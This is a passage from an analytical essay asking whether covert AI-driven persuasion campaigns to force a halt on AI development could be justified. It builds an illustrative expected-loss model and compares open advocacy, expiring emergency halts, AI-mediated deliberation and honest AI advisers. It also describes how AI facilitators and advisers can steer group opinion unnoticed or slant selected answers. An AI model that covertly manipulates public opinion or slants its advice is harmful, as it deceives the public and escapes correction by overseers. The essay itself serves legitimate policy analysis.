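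Ford's advisers thought that even a small chance of another pandemic like the one in 1918 justified the vaccination program, and perhaps it did. They were wrong about what would happen, as people in emergencies often are. But because the public knew who had received the vaccine and who had recommended it, the mistake lasted less than three months.

The comparison with torture is limited, because many people think torture is wrong even if the bomb is real, but few would say that about a misleading social media account if it saved everybody's life. The persuader can also reply that it doesn't need to be certain. A one-in-three chance of preventing extinction would be worth a great deal, and waiting for proof is also a risky choice. This is a good reply, but it means the persuader can't treat the need for secrecy as obvious. It now has to argue about probabilities and consequences, including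 what happens in the two cases out of three where it is wrong about something.

### How fast open persuasion has moved

The urgency reply also depends on the claim that open persuasion is slow, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the spring of 2020, within about three months of China's first report of a new kind of pneumonia, about half the world's people were under orders or advice to stay at home. Governments did this openly, and critics corrected some of their mistakes along the way. For example, US health officials told the public in March not to wear masks and reversed that advice in early April. But people could already see hospitals filling up, and there may be no such clear warning with AI.

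Campaigns about AI have been slower. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months, in an open letter that tens of thousands of people eventually signed. No leading lab paused. The pace picked up in 2026, when the employees' letter came out in July and Amodei called for a slowdown in September. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

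The accord was voluntary and set no dates. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump issued an executive order the same day, but executive orders direct federal agencies, and this one left the companies' promises voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the arrangement binding.

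On 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published dates for the promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. The dates are voluntary too, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

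| Campaign | Time taken | Result | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 restrictions | About 3 months | Half the world asked or ordered to stay at home | Residents, in many countries by law |
| Gain-of-function research | About 15 years | No US federal funding for the most dangerous experiments | Anyone who takes the money |
| Pause letter of March 2023 | More than 3 years so far | No pause | Nobody |
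| Employees' letter to the White House Accord | About 2 months | Promises of controls and audits | Nobody |
| Employees' letter to the December dates | About 4 months | The same promises, with dates | Nobody |

The last two rows make open persuasion look a little better than it is. People had been warning about AI for decades before July 2026, and several other things happened that summer and autumn, including a well-publicised resignation at Anthropic, so the letter may not deserve much credit for the accord. The accord also falls far short of a halt. A company could keep every promise in it and still train a far more dangerous model in February. If catastrophe is two years away, at this pace the world will have company audits by then but probably no treaty.

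The persuader can fairly use this against its critics, but it would still have to explain what secrecy would speed up. Most Americans in the polling cited earlier already opposed building superintelligence before it is shown to be safe, so ordinary voters don't seem to be the main obstacle. The administration prefers voluntary promises, Congress hasn't passed any of the competing bills, and a halt that bound only American companies would leave out China. A secret campaign aimed at American voters would have no effect on China and would do little to shorten the time it takes to draft a law.

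Covert persuasion might turn a vague opinion into one that decides elections, but the next congressional elections are in November 2028, nearly two years away. A persuader who thinks two years is too long would have to work on officials already in power, in several countries at once, and those officials have the most staff to check where a message came from.

The public record does let journalists ask each of the six companies in January for the name of its auditor, which a secret campaign wouldn't allow. A company that hasn't hired one will have broken a public promise but no law.

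## Weighing delay against an uncorrected mistake

A persuader who can't show that secrecy is necessary has to weigh the risk that catastrophe comes before an open argument ends against the risk of covertly bringing about an unnecessary halt. Few people would be able to tell that such a halt was a mistake.

### A model of the choice

The model is the author's own illustration, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a halt prevents it. The other quantities are:

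| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | Chance that covert persuasion brings about a halt, whether or not the danger is real | 0.9 |
| *a* | Chance that open debate favours a halt if the danger is real | 0.7 |
| *b* | Chance that open debate favours a halt if the danger isn't real | 0.2 |
| *d* | Chance that a real catastrophe comes before open debate finishes | 0.1 |
| *C* | Cost of a needless halt, if a catastrophe costs 1 | 0.1 |

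Covert persuasion does harm if the danger is real and the campaign fails, or if the danger isn't real and the campaign succeeds. Its expected loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)sC

Open debate prevents a real catastrophe only if it reaches the right answer in time, which has probability a(1 − d). Its expected loss is

p(1 − a(1 − d)) + (1 − p)bC

So covert persuasion has the lower expected loss when

p(s − a(1 − d)) > (1 − p)C(s − b)

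The left side is the extra protection that secrecy gives against a real danger, 0.27p with the starting values. The right side is the extra cost of needless halts, 0.07(1 − p). The comparison therefore favors covert persuasion when p is above 0.07/0.34, or about 21%. The median AI safety leader surveyed in February 2026 gave 25%, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 10% even for rapid progress. The two surveys asked different questions, but using 25% as p would favor covert persuasion and using 10% would not.

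A persuader that believes p is 50% expects to lose 0.095 by acting covertly and 0.195 by arguing openly, so secrecy seems to halve the loss. If the evidence supports only 10%, the expected losses are 0.091 and 0.055, and secrecy makes the loss about two-thirds larger. The persuader does the same calculation, with the same confidence, whether or not the evidence supports its 50%.

The persuader doesn't need to be sure of 50%, because only its average estimate matters in the model. If it thinks 50% and 10% are equally likely to be right, it should use 30%, which is still above the threshold. But an honest average must also give some weight to well-informed people who disagree, and the groups most likely to start a campaign are the ones whose estimates are unusually high.

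Urgency lowers the threshold considerably. If d rises to 0.8, so that catastrophe would probably arrive before the debate ended, the threshold falls to about 8%. The harm from a mistake matters just as much. If d is 0.1 but a needless halt would be permanent and as harmful as the catastrophe, so that C is 1, the threshold rises to about 72%.

No experiment can settle C. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live would set it very low, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a mistaken halt might only delay them. At C = 0.01 the threshold is about 2.5%, so almost anyone who takes AI risk seriously would have a reason to act covertly. Someone who counts only people alive now would set C much higher, because many of them are waiting for cures.

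### What the model leaves out

The model assigns the same loss to a needless halt however it came about, so it leaves out the objection that covert persuasion makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a needless halt carries a loss of 0.1 after an open debate but 0.3 after a covert campaign, because people take three times as long to discover and reverse it. The threshold then rises from 21% to 48%, so a persuader who is 50% confident that the AI is dangerous is only two percentage points above it.

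It also leaves out the risk of exposure. If journalists or rivals uncover three campaigns in ten, and exposure prevents the halt, s falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Open debate also prevents a real catastrophe 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9), so a persuader would gain nothing from secrecy even if it were certain of the danger. This result doesn't depend on C, so it should matter even to someone who thinks a needless halt does almost no harm.

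Finally, the model assumes that every halt works. Critics of an open proposal can point out loopholes, for example that a ban on data centres doesn't cover foreign ones. If a halt prevents the catastrophe 80% of the time after open debate and 60% of the time without it, the threshold rises to 66%.

| Change to the model | Threshold when d = 0.1 | Threshold when d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 8% |
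| A needless halt is as bad as the catastrophe (C = 1) | 72% | 48% |
| A needless halt costs three times as much after a covert campaign | 48% | 25% |
| Exposure stops three covert campaigns in ten | Covert never better | 8% |
| Open debate produces better-designed halts | 66% | 14% |
| Longer mistakes, exposure and worse design together | Covert never better | 39% |

Fairly modest corrections defeat the case for covert persuasion when there is plenty of time, but not in an acute emergency. There, a persuader that puts the probability at 50% still has a case even with the three corrections in the last row. However, d is also the persuader's own estimate, so a persuader that exaggerates how near the danger is will use the wrong column.

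Some harms are harder to quantify. An exposed campaign might discredit people who had argued honestly for a halt, since anyone could suspect them of belonging to it. In the experiment where people read a chatbot's hidden instructions, they judged the campaign behind it more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr leave open whether such people also turn against the cause. If they do, a failed covert campaign would lower the value of a for everyone else. The model also leaves out the wrong done to the people deceived, and the possibility that an opposing group is running its own covert campaign.

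The case for covert persuasion is strongest when open debate is slow or unreliable. Several proposals would make debate faster or more reliable, or would reduce the harm from mistakes, so the persuader has options besides covert persuasion and open debate as it now works.

### AI advocacy under its own name

The simplest alternative is to use the same persuasive AI openly. A campaign would publish its sponsor and aim, tell people what its chatbot is meant to do, and instruct the chatbot to make only accurate claims. In the model, the goal is to raise a and lower d without raising b.

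The accuracy rule protects b because, in the conspiracy experiments, it weakened the case for mostly false theories far more than the case against them. Outsiders could enforce the rule if they had the transcripts. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), language models and professional fact-checkers evaluated 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

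A campaign loses very little persuasive power by disclosing that its author is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

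Admitting the aim weakens persuasion more. It halved the effect in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and the loss may be larger among voters, who could close the window as soon as they read the notice, while participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Because a campaign could write a dishonest disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and auditable. They suggest drawing on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience. Those rules don't yet cover chatbots.

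Some campaigners think open warnings have been weak partly because they were timid. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and that asking for annual reports looks fishy if the bill's supporters believe everyone is about to die.

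His evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky, which states the danger bluntly. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Soares admits that this evidence is partly filtered. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, including some officials who praised the book in private. Praising a book is also much easier than voting for a halt. Still, the response suggests that *a* might be higher than campaigners assume, and campaigners can find out by speaking plainly, which risks much less than a secret campaign.

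Open advocacy helps least in an acute emergency. If it raised a from 0.7 to 0.8 and cut d from 0.8 to 0.6, the threshold would rise only from 8% to about 11%. The companies that would lose from a halt could use the same tools, probably with more money. And advocacy can't make a legislature vote. In mid-September 2026 three AI proposals were before the US Senate or about to be: John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators said none was moving. The window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

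### Emergency halts that expire

Legislatures can prepare for an emergency by passing a law that specifies what evidence would trigger a halt, who can order it and how long it lasts. This lowers d directly because the public debates the procedure beforehand, and officials then only have to decide whether the evidence meets the test. If such a law cut d from 0.8 to 0.3 and changed nothing else, the threshold for covert persuasion would rise from 8% to about 15%.

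The law has to pass first, and a persuader who thinks catastrophe is a year away won't have much confidence in a bill with no scheduled vote. A procedure also gives people a reason to fake the conditions that trigger it. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) warns that partisanship, gridlock and the manipulation of information have made it easier and more tempting for American presidents to invent crises so they can use special powers. A covert persuader could do the same with an AI emergency. A bad procedure could make this easier, because the persuader would need to convince only the few officials who judge the evidence.

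A time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken halt. Suppose a halt expires after one year unless the legislature renews it in an open debate, and each debate renews a necessary halt 90% of the time and a needless one 40% of the time. After three debates, a needless halt has about a 6% chance of still being in force (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A necessary halt has a 73% chance, so more than a quarter of necessary halts would end while the danger remained. Developers could also stockpile chips and wait for the halt to expire.

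Governments also readily renew temporary measures. *Permanent Emergency* recounts how France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, at first for 12 days, and then renewed it until 2017. Meanwhile, France passed anti-terrorism laws that gave the police and intelligence agencies wider powers.

The United States tried to prevent this with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act ended four emergencies still in force and made new ones expire after a year unless the president renewed them. Congress could also end one at any time, according to the Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers*. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now usually takes two-thirds of both houses. The Cato Institute judges that the act fell far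 short of its aims. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

The American time limit is weak because the person who renews an emergency is usually the one who wanted it. Ackerman (2004) proposed a stricter rule for terrorist emergencies, requiring the legislature to renew them every couple of months by larger and larger majorities, ending at 80%. Applied to an AI halt, this rule would let a determined minority end it. The rule suits a danger that fades, as the threat from a single terrorist attack usually does, but the danger from AI might grow during a halt as chips become cheaper.

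Time limits help against covert persuasion only if the renewal debates are open. They also make mistakes less harmful, which makes covert action look better in the model. Cutting C from 0.1 to 0.03 lowers the threshold from 21% to 7%. A persuader who wants a lasting halt would campaign in secret before every renewal. If it won 90% of those votes whether or not the halt was needed, needless and necessary halts would each have a 73% chance of surviving three renewals.

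### Deliberation with help from an AI

Good public deliberation can be very slow. In the early 2000s, Americans who needed a new kidney complained that the system for allocating kidneys was unfair, for instance to healthy older people. Patients, doctors and other members of the public took 20 years and several rounds of consultation to agree on a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* and ask whether AI could make such a process faster.

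Several of them had already built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, which they described in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by talking. Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system writes a new one.

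*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the system wrote in seconds a statement that took human mediators several minutes, and that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements. The groups were also less divided afterwards. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than their numbers would justify.

Tessler and colleagues suggest how this might work with more people. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among the ten groups, and people could check the statement at each level. Without these steps, it would be hard to tell whether a summary of a thousand opinions included opinions the AI had made up.

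*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a faster mediator, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so human attention limits how fast it can go. The system would therefore lower d by less than the mediator's speedup from minutes to seconds suggests.

A more serious problem for error correction is that the system aims for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's criticism that Habermas never meant deliberation to have that aim. A statement that almost everybody can sign may leave out an objection that only one person thought of, and on AI risk that objection might be correct.

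Trials since then have tested AI in live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two, with 879 people. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to split money among three charities, and their choices helped decide where a real $7,200 went. In some rounds, an AI summarised the discussion or stepped in when it went off course.

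The AI didn't significantly improve agreement, but it moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People trusted the process more in the same conditions where the AI steered the result. They also said it made the discussion more inclusive, though participation in the transcripts was no more equal. Nobody had told the AI to favour any charity. A covert persuader who controlled the facilitator could steer on purpose, and the participants might be grateful.

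An AI can steer a group without any official role. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents played a game that required them to agree on how to describe abstract pictures. The agents changed which conventions the groups settled on, through many small, sensible adjustments. To an outsider, the result may look like a consensus people reached on their own. The game had nothing to do with politics, so the effect might be weaker on questions people care about.

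A safer design keeps the AI out of the group's discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that took no side and asked what they believed, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

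Groups that used the chatbot before their discussion scored better on an index of how well people justify their views and respect counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions. People who used the chatbot changed their minds earlier, but by the end of the discussion they had moved no further than anyone else, which is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't steering them.

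The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, so a chatbot that asks good questions might do little for a campaign team, whose members mostly share one view. The language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions, although people checked a sample of the scores. The index measures the manners and reasoning of a discussion, so a group could score well and still be wrong. Neither this trial nor the charity trials tested whether AI helped people reach a correct answer, which is what a and b depend on.

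*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes an AI that finds agreement people already have from one that writes an agreement for them. People often misjudge what others think, and showing them accurate charts of opinion can make them more willing to act together. This could help bring about a halt, since most Americans polled already opposed building superintelligence before it is shown to be safe. A group that published this finding and asked for a law would need to change fewer minds than a persuader who started without public support. The group would also need accurate polls, which is one more reason to object to a campaign that fills public debate with fake voices.

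### An adviser for everyone

Another proposal is to give everyone a capable AI adviser that tells them the truth. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines advisers that have reliable ways of finding out what is true and enough in common that people can trust the reasoning of each other's advisers. If runaway AI progress were dangerous, the advisers would tell their users. Each user would know that everyone else was hearing the same thing, so public opinion could change quickly. Governments with similar advisers might stop racing because each would understand the strategic situation it shared with its rivals.

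Goldhaber doesn't want the advisers to be designed to support a halt, because people lose their reason to trust the advice if the developers choose its conclusion in advance. The proposal differs from a covert campaign even if both end in a halt, because an honest adviser would also tell people if the danger was small. In the model, good advisers would raise a and lower both b and d.

There is some evidence that today's chatbots influence people in a reasonable way. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared them with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts and then give their opinions again. The researchers had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six AI models about either policies from earlier polls or travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move opinion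 in the same direction as the polls had, and the travel conversations didn't.

However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls but not after the conversations with chatbots. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, so nobody has to answer a neighbour who disagrees.

The six models also had very similar effects, though six different companies made them. This is reassuring if the models are right about AI risk, but if they share a mistake, a hundred million people could come to share it too. Under the jury theorem, those people's agreement would add no evidence that they were right, because their votes would come from the same source. Hewitt and colleagues add that a chatbot may move opinion in the same direction as deliberation does, but for quite different reasons.

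Goldhaber lists several ways the plan could fail. An adviser might flatter its user's existing beliefs. AI companies would have an incentive to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks, and many groups would call their AI truthful when it wasn't. People might be unable to check whether the advice was good. Building trustworthy advisers might also take longer than building more powerful AI, so they would arrive after the emergency.

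A trusted adviser would also be well suited to covert persuasion. A company could leave most of the advice honest and slant only the answers about a halt, as the bookselling chatbots slanted their descriptions. To prevent this, outsiders would need to test the advisers regularly and publish the results, and users would need to be able to switch to an adviser from a company with different interests.

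### Acting first and asking afterwards

The options so far all require the persuader to wait for somebody. The legal scholar Oren Gross offers a way to act at once without giving up correction entirely. In *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), he argues that officials facing a grave crisis may sometimes break the law if they openly admit what they did and why. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve or punish them. Their actions remain illegal, and they can't know beforehand whether the public will forgive them. Gross thinks this uncertainty will discourage officials from acting unless the stakes are very high.

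His best example is George Little, an American naval captain at the turn of the nineteenth century. The United States was fighting France at sea, and a law let the president order the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little captured the *Flying Fish* on its way out of a French port, but it turned out to be Danish and therefore neutral. In 1804 the Supreme Court made Little pay damages, because a president's order can't make an illegal act legal. Congress later decided he had acted for the good of the country and paid the damages for him.

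Thomas Jefferson compared an official in this position to a guardian who strikes a good bargain for a child without permission. When the child grows up, the guardian has to explain, "I thought it my duty to risk myself for you," and accept the child's verdict.

Gross wrote about government officials, but a covert persuader could adopt the same rule. The persuader would bring about the halt in secret, then publish its instructions, messages and reasons within a few months and ask the public whether to keep the halt. Suppose d is 0.8, and the public then judges as well as it would have in an open debate, keeping a necessary halt 70% of the time and a needless one 20% of the time. Suppose also that the loss from a needless halt is only 0.01 if the public soon ends it. On these assumptions, acting first would beat waiting for debate whenever p is above about 1%, which would make this a very good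 plan for an emergency.

The assumption about the public is the weak point. Captain Little hadn't changed Congress's opinion of the *Flying Fish* before Congress judged him, but a persuader would be judged by the same people it had just persuaded. If the campaign left them so convinced that they kept a necessary halt 90% of the time and a needless one 80% of the time, the threshold would be about 7%, almost the same as for covert persuasion with no confession. In the conspiracy experiments, a second chatbot undid the first one's persuasion, but it had the full record and answered each false claim within minutes. The persuader would have to pay for something similar for millions of people, and argue sincerely against its own earlier claims.

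Gross concedes that the public may get it wrong, and that his model sets no limit on what the public can approve after the fact. He relies on people's attachment to their freedoms, and says that if they have lost that attachment, no other model of emergency powers is likely to help much.

The persuader also has a reason to break its promise. On the figures that made Gross's rule look excellent, a persuader who believes p is above about 19% would expect a smaller loss by staying silent, because confessing gives the public a chance to end a halt that the persuader thinks is necessary. Elections, courts and colleagues can force officials to reveal the truth, but a small team with a very persuasive AI might have nobody to make it do so.

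The persuader could commit itself to disclosure by giving all its records to an independent person, with instructions to publish them on a fixed date. That person would have to learn about the campaign before it began, and could ask to see the evidence for the danger, point out a flaw in the policy, or refuse to take part.
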